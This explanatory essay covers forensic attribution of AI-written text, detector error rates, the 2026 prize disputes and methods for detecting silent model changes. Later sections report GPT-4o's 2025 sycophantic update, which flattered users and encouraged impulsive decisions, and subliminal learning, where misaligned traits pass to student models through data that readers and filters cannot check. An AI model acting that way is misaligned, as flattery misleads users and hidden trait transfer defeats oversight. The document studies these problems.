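Wrongly attributing a text to a model can do more harm than misjudging a model's style, such as GPT's fondness for maxims, because a student may lose a degree or a novelist a prize. Before accusing anyone, an investigator needs to know how often the method is wrong, on what kinds of text, and how likely the accusation was to be true before the analysis.

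### Closed and open lists of suspects

Attribution is easiest when the list of suspects is closed, meaning that the author must be on it. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, cite the murders of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005, after which the killers texted the victims' families from the victims' phones. In such cases, few people could have had the phone, so a linguist mainly has to decide whether the messages fit the victim's writing habits or the suspect's.

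Investigators rarely have a short list of candidates for model text. Dozens of models could have written it, including some they have never tested, and so could a person. A classifier trained on a closed list will pick from that list even when the true author isn't on it, which is why Sun and colleagues' program labelled most of Grok's texts as ChatGPT's. Attribution without a list is now sometimes possible, though, even for human authors. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, given no candidates, could identify the author of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference.

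Most accusations call for verification. To verify "Claude wrote this", an investigator has to consider whether another model or a person could have written the text. For "an AI wrote this", the only alternative is a person. In both cases, the investigator has to know how the suspected author writes and how common the same habits are among the other possible authors.

### Likelihood ratios and prior odds

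Forensic scientists express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. If $E$ is the evidence, $H_1$ the hypothesis that the suspect wrote the text and $H_2$ the hypothesis that someone else did, then

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The ratio shows how far the evidence should change the odds that applied before anyone examined the writing:

$$\text{posterior odds} = LR \times \text{prior odds}$$

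Suppose, with invented figures, that one model ends 25% of its news articles on a quotation, and that only 1% of articles from other sources end that way. If a disputed article ends on a quotation, the likelihood ratio is 25 in favour of the model having written it. But if the model writes only one in every 100 articles of this kind, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The posterior odds are then 25 to 99, and the probability that the model wrote the article is only about 20%.

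Out of 10,000 articles, the model wrote 100, and 25 of those end on a quotation. Other sources wrote the remaining 9,900, and 99 of those end on a quotation. An investigator who selects every article that ends on a quotation gets 124 articles, 25 of which the model wrote.

The usual mistake here, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to hear that only 1% of other sources share a habit and conclude that the suspect is 99% likely to be guilty.

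A second habit with a ratio of 25 would raise the probability to about 86% if the two habits occur independently. But if articles that end on a quotation nearly always have the second habit too, the second habit adds almost no evidence. Mosteller and Wallace had the same problem with Hamilton's and Madison's vocabulary.

The ratio's denominator is usually harder to estimate, because it depends on who the other possible authors are. If they include a model trained on the suspect's outputs, the habit might appear in 20% of their articles instead of 1%. The ratio would then fall from 25 to 1.25, making the evidence nearly worthless. An analyst who has compared Claude only with GPT and Gemini can't say much about a text that Kimi K3 might have written.

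In court, an analyst normally reports the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to the judge or jury, who have heard the other evidence. Teachers and prize administrators have to estimate both the ratio and the prior odds, but they often estimate neither.

### Verification methods built for human authors

The impostors method addresses the problem that some candidate is always nearest to a disputed text, even if none of them wrote it. The analyst collects writing by the suspect and by, say, 100 "impostors", other people who write in the same genre. A program picks half of the measured features at random, checks whose writing is closest to the disputed text on those features, and repeats this with other random halves. If the suspect comes first in 90 rounds out of 100, the resemblance doesn't depend on a few features that happen to match. The ranking-based version that Zeng and Nini tested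 also gives some credit for coming second or third.

LambdaG, which Nini helped to develop, concentrates on grammar. It replaces most content words with grammatical labels, so that "she quickly opened the door" becomes something like "she ADVERB VERB the NOUN". The program learns from the suspect's known writing how probable each item is after the ones before it, and learns the same from samples of other people's writing. It then adds up the differences over the disputed text:

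$$\lambda_G = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(w_i \mid \text{context}, G_A)}{P(w_i \mid \text{context}, G_j)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$th of the text's $n$ items, $G_A$ is the grammar model built from the suspect's writing, and $G_1$ to $G_r$ are grammar models built from other people's writing. If the suspect follows "all of" with "the" 60% of the time and other people do so 30% of the time, each "all of the" in the disputed text favours the suspect by a factor of two. A positive total suggests that the suspect wrote the text, and a negative total suggests that somebody else did.

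Neural verifiers learn from large collections of writing by known authors to place texts by the same person close together. Whichever method produces the score, it still has to be converted into a likelihood ratio, a step known as calibration. Zeng and Nini used logistic regression for this.

One study tested whether someone could use a chatbot to frame another person. It used emails by 76 employees of the energy company Enron, text messages and chats by 46 people, and tweets by 60 British users. GPT-4o received samples of one person's writing and rewrote a text by somebody else in that person's style. Within each collection, every imitation started from the same text, so any difference in the scores had to come from the imitation, not the subject matter.

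Both neural and non-neural verifiers rejected the imitations. Some rejected them even more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to GPT-4o's vocabulary, which was more varied and less predictable than the human writers'.

A human imitator had failed in a similar way. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, on a cruise around the world and wrote emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. But the linguists on the case saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

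GPT-4o is an old model, and Zeng and Nini tested only prompting. Training a model on the target's writing may work better, since a small model trained on Prishvin's diaries got past Burrows' original Delta. Newer models may also need fewer samples. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the names of Reddit accounts and the forums they posted in, and had it write two comments in the style of each account. For 74 of 166 accounts that it knew well and could recognise from real comments, the model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, the result doesn't show that they would deceive a forensic verifier.

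When a verifier rejects a text, it shows that the supposed author probably didn't write it, but not that a model did. *Be Sure to Use the Same Writing Style* (2025), a study from New York University, came closer to treating models as possible authors. The researchers used a verifier trained on more than 275,000 pairs of fan fiction texts, all apparently written by people. It compares two texts on features such as three-letter sequences and patterns of function words, and estimates from the differences whether one person wrote both.

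Researchers gave several early models extracts from fan fiction and asked them to continue in the same style. GPT-2's continuations were the closest to the human originals. Those by GPT-3 and ChatGPT were very different from the originals but very similar to each other, and LLaMA's results were mixed. A verifier trained without machine-generated text could therefore treat a model as an author with a recognisable style, though it might have attributed GPT-3's and ChatGPT's continuations to one writer. Those two models were closely related, and neither study tested whether a verifier can distinguish current models from different laboratories.

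### Identifying the model behind a chatbot

Investigators of online fraud often have only a conversation to work from. They may want to know which model is running a scam account, or whether the same operation runs two accounts. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) treats the first problem as attribution and the second as a kind of verification.

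They define an agent as a model together with its system prompt, the hidden instructions its operator gives it. They wrote or generated 40 system prompts and combined them with six models: two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Qwen model, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The small Qwen model also acted as a "detective", holding ordinary conversations with every agent on 70 topics, such as customer complaints and negotiations. The detective avoided strange or hostile questions, because a scammer who noticed them might stop replying or change the agent.

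A simple classifier that counted words, letter sequences and punctuation identified the right model 98% of the time. It distinguished the two sizes of GPT-OSS with 95% accuracy. These results are impressive for a few turns of conversation, but every model was small or old, and the classifier only had to choose among six. Real scammers may use any model and don't reveal which, so White and colleagues could not measure how accurate attribution is for agents in actual use.

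System prompts were harder to identify. Given two possible prompts, the classifier chose the right one 91.4% of the time on average. With more candidates, a different classifier, built from a language model, generally got no more than 63% right. Paraphrased prompts were also hard to tell apart, which makes sense because prompts with the same meaning should produce much the same behaviour.

White and colleagues trained a neural network to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, since nobody can collect examples for every prompt a scammer might write. They tested it on prompts it had not seen in training. The agents in each non-matching pair used the same model and differed only in their instructions. They report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation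 gives 1.

| Conversations per agent | AUC | Matching pairs found | Non-matching pairs wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 36.7% | 9.5% | about 4 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 76.1% | 7.3% | about 10 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Suppose an investigator compares a new scam with 100 known ones and thinks exactly one of them matches. With 50 conversations from each agent, a flag raises the probability that a given pair matches from 1% to just under 10%. That is useful for deciding which accounts to examine next, but a poor basis for naming a culprit.

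The network also worked on five airlines' customer service assistants, with an AUC of 0.87 after the researchers removed the airlines' names and the opening messages and disguised the destinations. On conversations with suspected scammers from Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, the AUC was 0.96 at first. Much of that came from scammers who sent the same messages repeatedly, and removing the duplicates lowered it to 0.81.

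When another model paraphrased every reply, the AUC fell by 0.10, but combining ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94. White and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on content than on style. It may be detecting what an agent has instructions to do, which is good evidence of a shared script. They also treat a shared script as a sign of a shared criminal organisation, but that is a further inference, since two gangs could copy or buy the same script.

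### Detecting whether a person or a model wrote a text

Schools, publishers and prizes usually want to know only whether AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues tested how well AI systems can tell, using 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. They compared ten general-purpose models, which received one text and a short prompt, with detectors trained for the job, such as Pangram. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, which also gave the project free credits.

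The table shows how often some of the systems labelled the prose as AI-written. The middle column covers texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the words.

| System | Texts wholly by AI | Human ideas, AI prose | English texts wholly by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
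| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | Not comparable | 0.00% |

The last column gives the false-positive rates, based on 9,687 documents. Carbon wrongly flagged one of them and Pangram none. Even a result of zero leaves some uncertainty, because a detector with a true rate of 0.01% would make no mistakes on a test of this size more than a third of the time.

This is strong evidence that the best systems can recognise wholly machine-written prose, and the ability is recent. On a smaller sample, accuracy on prose averaged 55% for GPT-4o from 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026. Someone who asked a chatbot a year or two ago whether AI had written a story was therefore using a much less accurate detector.

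#### Newer texts

Many of the documents were old enough that the models may have been trained on them, so Desai and colleagues also used 1,000 news articles published after all the tested models had been released. The leading models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram had labelled human, with Carbon at the low end.

Nobody knows how many of those flags were mistakes. A journalist may have used a recent model that Pangram failed to recognise, in which case the other model's flag was correct. Since Pangram's own label decided which articles counted as human, the test also can't measure how often Pangram mislabels human writing as AI-generated. A sensible user would still plan for a higher false positive rate on new writing than the 0.01% measured on the old collections.

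The difference between those rates matters a great deal when AI texts are rare. For example, a competition might receive 10,000 stories by people and 100 by AI, and use a detector that catches 97% of the AI stories. These figures are invented, but they are in the range that Desai and colleagues measured.

| Human stories wrongly flagged | AI stories caught | People falsely accused | Share of accusations that are false |
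|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 97 | 50 | 34% |
| 5% | 97 | 500 | 84% |

At an error rate of 0.5%, about a third of the accusations are false, even though the detector correctly identifies 99.5% of the human stories. That proportion depends just as much on how many people cheat. Pangram labelled 770 of 1,559 recent public peer reviews as AI-generated, but hardly any of the recent stories that Desai and colleagues gathered, mostly from literary magazines. If half the texts in a batch are AI-generated, only about one accusation in 200 is false at the same error rate. A flag on a peer review is therefore much better evidence of AI use than one on a short story.

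#### Edited and mixed texts

Most detectors did worst on human writing that a model had revised. Part of the problem is deciding what counts as a mistake. Desai and colleagues counted a text as AI-written if a model had edited it at all, though the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-written only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score it on these texts.

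The content of an edited text can also be misleading. Opus 5.5 recognised the AI prose in about 80% of the texts with human ideas. When it cited a date in such a text as evidence that the text predated language models, it was right only 35% of the time. The human original may well have been that old even though the AI wording was newer.

An accusation should specify what the writer is supposed to have done, because a competition might allow writers to have a model correct their grammar but forbid them to have it rewrite a draft or invent the plot. A detector's percentage doesn't show which of these happened. Rewriting can also hide the source of a text. Paraphrase weakened the evidence, without removing it, in both Desai and colleagues' work on human authors and White and colleagues' work on agents.

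### Two literary prizes in 2026

In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. According to Dawn's *Short story contest marred by 'AI allegations'* (2026), social media users thought the story read as if a language model had written it, and others then ran parts of it through AI detectors. Some claimed that Nazir's photograph looked artificial.

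*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) recounts that somebody also ran all the winning stories since the prize began in 2012 through Pangram, which classified three, including Nazir's, as at least partly AI-written. Sharon Aruparayil, who wrote another of the flagged stories, denied using AI and sent the organisers material showing how the story had developed, according to The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. Granta's publisher asked Claude about Nazir's story, and Claude replied that a person had almost certainly not written it unaided. Desai and colleagues say that people mocked the magazine for this, but argue that it was "just a few months early".

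With five regional winners a year, Pangram must have examined about 75 stories. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of stories like these, three or more false flags would occur less than 1% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 5%, three or four would be normal. Concluding from the first calculation that the writers were 99% likely to have used AI would be the prosecutor's fallacy again. The readers' suspicions aren't separate evidence, since readers and detectors may well have reacted to the same features of the prose.

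The main dispute is over which error rate applies. Kejera argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English, and cites research from Stanford. Desai and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, at least for Pangram 4.1. It flagged none of the human-written English texts in their collection, which included 657 essays by people learning English. But a learner's essay has little in common with literary fiction from Trinidad, and a low average error rate across 24 collections could hide a higher rate for one kind of writing. A more direct check would be to test stories that Caribbean, African and Asian writers published before language models existed. The results for the prize's early winners provide a little evidence of this kind.

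The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated for a month without using AI tools. Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, explains that submitting unpublished work to such tools raised concerns about ownership and consent, and that the tools "cannot provide conclusive evidence on their own". The foundation instead interviewed the regional winners about how they had worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It was satisfied that AI had not written any of the winning stories.

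Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June from 7,806 entries, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that Granta ended its partnership with the prize. The foundation later postponed the opening of the 2027 competition to January so it could review its safeguards, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026).

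A similar dispute began in October, when the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". According to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026), The Atlantic reported that Pangram had classified the whole story as AI-generated except for a quotation from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied the allegation and said the story drew on family life during Zimbabwe's economic troubles. Mutsaka adds that some people on social media questioned whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors.

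The Caine Prize had an independent digital forensics investigator examine the metadata of the drafts, four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The prize also interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and traced the work from the first idea in April 2025 to completion that June. It found no evidence that AI had produced the story, let the award stand, and said that detection tools alone were "not a reliable basis for determining authorship".

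Both organisations thus relied on the kind of material that genetic critics study. Drafts have an advantage over a detector's score because they are evidence about one writer and one story, not an error rate measured on other people's texts. Their weight still depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable these drafts are if the writer composed the story than if a model supplied some of it. Hours of editing show that somebody worked on a document, but not where each sentence came from. A full history of small changes, like the keystroke log of David Troch's story, would be more informative than four saved files. However, an innocent writer who composes by hand or deletes old versions may have nothing to show.

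### What courts and prize organisers accept

Courts accepted linguistic evidence about authorship long before chatbots existed. At the 2008 trial of Jenny Nicholl's killer, the linguist Malcolm Coulthard gave evidence about messages sent from her phone. Zeng and Nini say that the likelihood ratio framework underpins how forensic evidence is admitted and interpreted, and they criticise most earlier work on authorship verification for only sorting texts into "same author" and "different author". In the United States, a federal judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence may consider whether the method has a known error rate.

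That last test is difficult for anyone trying to prove that a particular model wrote a text. The relevant error rate is the one for texts of the same genre and length, and for the models available at the time. Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words, so their figures are of little use for judging a two-line message. Developers also release new models faster than researchers can measure the old ones, so an expert might have to give a court figures for models that the defendant never used.

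The prize organisers have not ruled out detectors altogether. Farook calls them "useful indicators" and says that the Commonwealth Foundation has begun discussing their proper use with other organisations. For 2027, the Caine Prize will require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers, give its judges guidance on raising concerns, and publish its procedure for reviewing them. A declaration establishes in advance what the writer has promised, which is often unclear when someone is accused of "using AI", but it doesn't make a false statement easier to detect.

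## Detecting that a model has changed

An expert witness who tested Claude last month may have tested a different model from the one offered under that name today. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that companies can change a model's weights, safety policies or servers while customers keep using the same address. Detecting a change in behaviour should be easier than identifying a model, because the investigator only has to compare two sets of texts and doesn't have to name the exact version behind either, which AI readers almost always failed to do.

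### What can look like a change

Two samples from the same model can differ by chance. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 10 of 100 answers in March and 16 of 100 in April. An unchanged model would produce a gap that large about one time in five. With the same percentages but 1,000 answers each month, it would do so less than one time in 10,000.

The company may also have changed the hidden instructions, or system prompt, and left the weights alone. In 2025, X ran its chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt three times. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Anyone who wants to call a behaviour a trait of the model should care whether the prompt or the weights caused it, though users may not.

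Counts from live conversations also depend on who is using the model and what they ask. OpenAI's figures on goblins came partly from ChatGPT's ordinary traffic. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less in March 2026, and OpenAI attributes the drop to retiring the Nerdy personality, not to retraining. Someone with only the counts might have concluded that OpenAI had corrected the model.

Sending the same prompts before and after a suspected change removes differences in the audience, but the hidden instructions may still differ, and an outsider usually can't see them.

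### The before-and-after test

The investigator chooses a set of prompts, collects many answers to each, and later collects the same number again with the same settings. The investigator then calculates the distance between the two collections, using Burrows' Delta or another measure. Interpreting that distance requires knowing how far apart two collections from an unchanged model would be.

One way to find out is to split the answers from a single date into random halves and measure the distance between them. The halves need to be as large as the collections in the real comparison. A permutation test applies the same idea to all the answers at once. A program pools them, relabels them "before" and "after" at random, and measures the distance again. If it does this $B$ times, and $D_b$ is the distance on the $b$th attempt, the probability of a distance at least as large as the real one, $D$,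 is roughly

$$p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[D_b \geq D]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the real distance is 0.30 and only 8 of 1,000 random relabellings reach 0.30, $p$ is 0.008, and chance is a poor explanation. The relabelling should stay within each prompt, so that a poem never changes places with a recipe.

Frequent testing causes false alarms. An investigator who tests an unchanged model every day and treats any p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a change will report about 18 changes a year.

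*Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from one-word answers, provides a baseline for detecting change. Fourteen models' most common answers matched those from a few weeks to three months earlier on 89% of questions. When a single day's answers were split in half, the most common answers in the two halves matched on 84% of questions, though each half had fewer samples. By this coarse measure, the models showed no sign of having changed.

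### Model equality testing

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies charge customers to use copies of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked whether those companies were serving the models Meta had released. A company can save money by storing the weights less precisely (quantisation), or can train the model further or substitute another one.

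They compared answers from each company with answers from Meta's own weights. The same test can compare one company's answers on two dates. It scores the similarity of two answers, $y$ and $y'$, by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = y'_i]$$

If $P$ is the reference model and $Q$ the one under test, the distance between them is

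$$\text{average } k \text{ within } P + \text{average } k \text{ within } Q - 2 \times \text{average } k \text{ between } P \text{ and } Q$$

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two of the company's answers match at 14, and a reference answer and a company answer match at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 9), or 8. If both sets of answers came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

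Comparing answers position by position was a weakness in LLMbench, but here an extra word misaligns answers within each set as well as between the sets, so it adds noise without creating a false difference.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they made themselves. They used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and had the models continue each one for up to 50 tokens. With 10 continuations per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the output) a median of 77.4% of the time. It always detected when one model had replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it distinguished Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B 76% of the time.

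They then tested 31 commercial versions of Llama from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and sample answers suggested their output was less varied than that of the originals. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test can't show what Perplexity had done. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output.

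*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to companies that resell access to other developers' models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o mini" wrote differently from the official versions on two sets of difficult questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a reseller as honest, because the result covers only the prompts in the sample.

### Alarms that need almost no text

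Chauvin, Le Merrer and their colleagues looked for much smaller changes. They sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. To compare this method with others, they made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The AUC in the table shows how well each method separated altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

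| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

One study monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Two of the companies the researchers contacted said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. One of the suspected changes was probably a superficial change to a tokenizer, since the probabilities had stayed the same.

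Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supplied token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a method that uses only text. They look for prompts to which a model, at temperature zero, sometimes gives one first word and sometimes another, because the two are almost exactly tied in probability. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives the same word every time.

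When two answers to a prompt are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all of five such prompts is about one in a thousand. With five prompts and three answers to each, the method achieved an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. In 23 days of monitoring, it found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One company confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

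Even large developers would benefit from such monitoring. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

These methods are good at detecting that a model has changed, but they show almost nothing about what has changed. A humanities scholar could use one to decide when to collect a new set of essays and stories from the model, then compare them with the old ones.

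### Style across versions

Some changes of style affect the whole industry. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared models' texts on health misinformation and found that a model's generation (2024 or 2026) predicted its style better than its family did. Each laboratory may still have its own style despite the large effect of generation, as with the effect of genre on Biber's features. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that 2025 models used a much narrower range of punctuation than the earlier generation.

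*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had models write research papers and found the phrase "rather than" in every paper by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. GPT-4o used it at a small fraction of their rate. But three recent Claude models also used it in nearly every paper. A scholar who compared only GPT-4o with GPT-6 Sol might therefore mistake an industry-wide trend for an effect of OpenAI's training.

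Measuring other companies' models over the same period can show whether a change is part of a wider fashion. An abrupt change at one laboratory, like the one between Kimi K2.6 and K3, is harder to explain as fashion.

### Whether conduct changes with style

A model's writing can change without any important change in its behaviour. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, and after only 42 training steps they could detect a change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles, though it would not have mattered to anyone reading an encyclopaedia entry.

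Differences in text also moderately predicted differences in performance on a programming test. The textual distance between two versions accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores ($R^2 = 0.392$).

In some of the exceptions, reading the outputs reveals more than scoring them. Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B and a heavily quantised version of the same model had similar, very low scores on the programming test. But Perplexity's version wrote code that didn't work but was plausible enough that it might fool a programmer. The quantised version wrote nonsense full of exclamation marks, which a programmer would discard immediately.

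### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this behaviour got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

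Before the launch, OpenAI's standard behaviour evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and now says the testers "were picking up on a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

This is good evidence that experienced readers can notice a shift that measurements miss, but it is less clear that they recognised what had shifted. Nobody flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, which were a symptom of the change in its conduct.

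OpenAI's measurements failed partly because they included no test for sycophancy before launch. Its trial with users recorded whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so users were likely to approve of the same fault that the thumbs-up reward had encouraged. The testers had an advantage because they could notice something nobody had thought to measure. A specific test for sycophancy might have caught the problem, and OpenAI has since decided to include one.

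We also can't tell from this case how often the testers are wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and it doesn't report how many of them also felt slightly off to somebody. If testers had misgivings about every update, their misgivings about this one would be weak evidence. OpenAI has still promised to block future launches based on such judgements, even when its trials with users look good.

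An outsider would have struggled to separate the effects of the model from those of its system prompt. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system prompt that "had unintended behavior effects". On the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on the Monday it began restoring the old model. Daily outside tests might have detected three changes in under a week, at least one of which left the weights unchanged.

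### How the goblins spread

The spread of goblin metaphors in OpenAI's model was a change of style with little obvious effect on conduct, but it shows how a reward can alter behaviour well beyond its intended use. OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Tracking the model through training, it found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

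Training on earlier outputs may have made the habit worse. If a developer trains a model on earlier answers and some of the highly rated ones mention goblins, the model becomes more likely to mention them too. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5.

Finding the cause took months. The first complaints, in November 2025, were that the model had become overfamiliar, and the search for verbal tics included "goblin" only because a safety researcher had seen the word a few times. OpenAI traced the habit to the Nerdy reward after releasing GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. It then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

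The search also turned up the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre", "pigeon" and "frog", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A word count can show that "frog" is common, but someone has to read the sentences to find out whether users had asked about frogs.

The goblins were easy to trace because they were conspicuous. If the same process had spread a tendency to flatter people or hide mistakes, there might have been no odd word to reveal it.

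### Subliminal learning

Other traits can pass from one model to another through text in which readers cannot see them. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025, and Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes their experiments. In one experiment, a teacher model that favoured owls continued sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal.

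The effect extended beyond harmless preferences. Students trained on numbers from a "misaligned" teacher, one that gave malicious-seeming answers, were more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. The researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that had generated the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones were associated with a trait.

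The original study found the effect only when the teacher and student were very similar, such as models built from the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that fits this. Telling a teacher to love owls does nearly the same thing as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. A student trained on the teacher's output learns a similar vector, which would mean something different in an unrelated model.

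#### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Later researchers have reproduced the effect but disagree about how robust it is. Much of the dispute concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that takes relatively little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of the addition.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. They trained one student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. When asked about its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with a prompt that called it Qwen, its real name.

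Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the finding about middling ranks. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and declined as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. More data strengthened the effect, and full training needed far more data than low-rank training.

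*Subliminal Steering* (2026) produced the effect without LoRA by adding a steering vector directly to the teacher. The paper acknowledges that ordinary subliminal learning doesn't occur reliably for all traits and models. Subliminal learning is therefore real but depends heavily on how the developer trains the student.

A student may also pick up something cruder than a preference. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained some students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked for an animal they loved, these students named a cat 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the subject of cats without the teacher's attitude to them. With the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference.

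#### What a reader of the training data misses

Because of subliminal learning, harmless-looking training data is weak evidence that the student model is harmless. A close reader can't detect a trait by reading a list of numbers, and a stylometrist who found that some numbers were unusually common would have no way to connect them with a preference for owls.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) showed in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the trait is nevertheless in the data. They replaced the teacher's unknown system prompt with a list of adjustable numbers, which they tuned to make the training data as probable as possible under the model. Then they had the model put this artificial prompt into words and kept the wording that best predicted the data. That wording named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

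They also had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, propose prompts after seeing examples of the data and the scores of earlier proposals. It failed in all 20 attempts. One of its suggestions for the cat data was "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver." The successful method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

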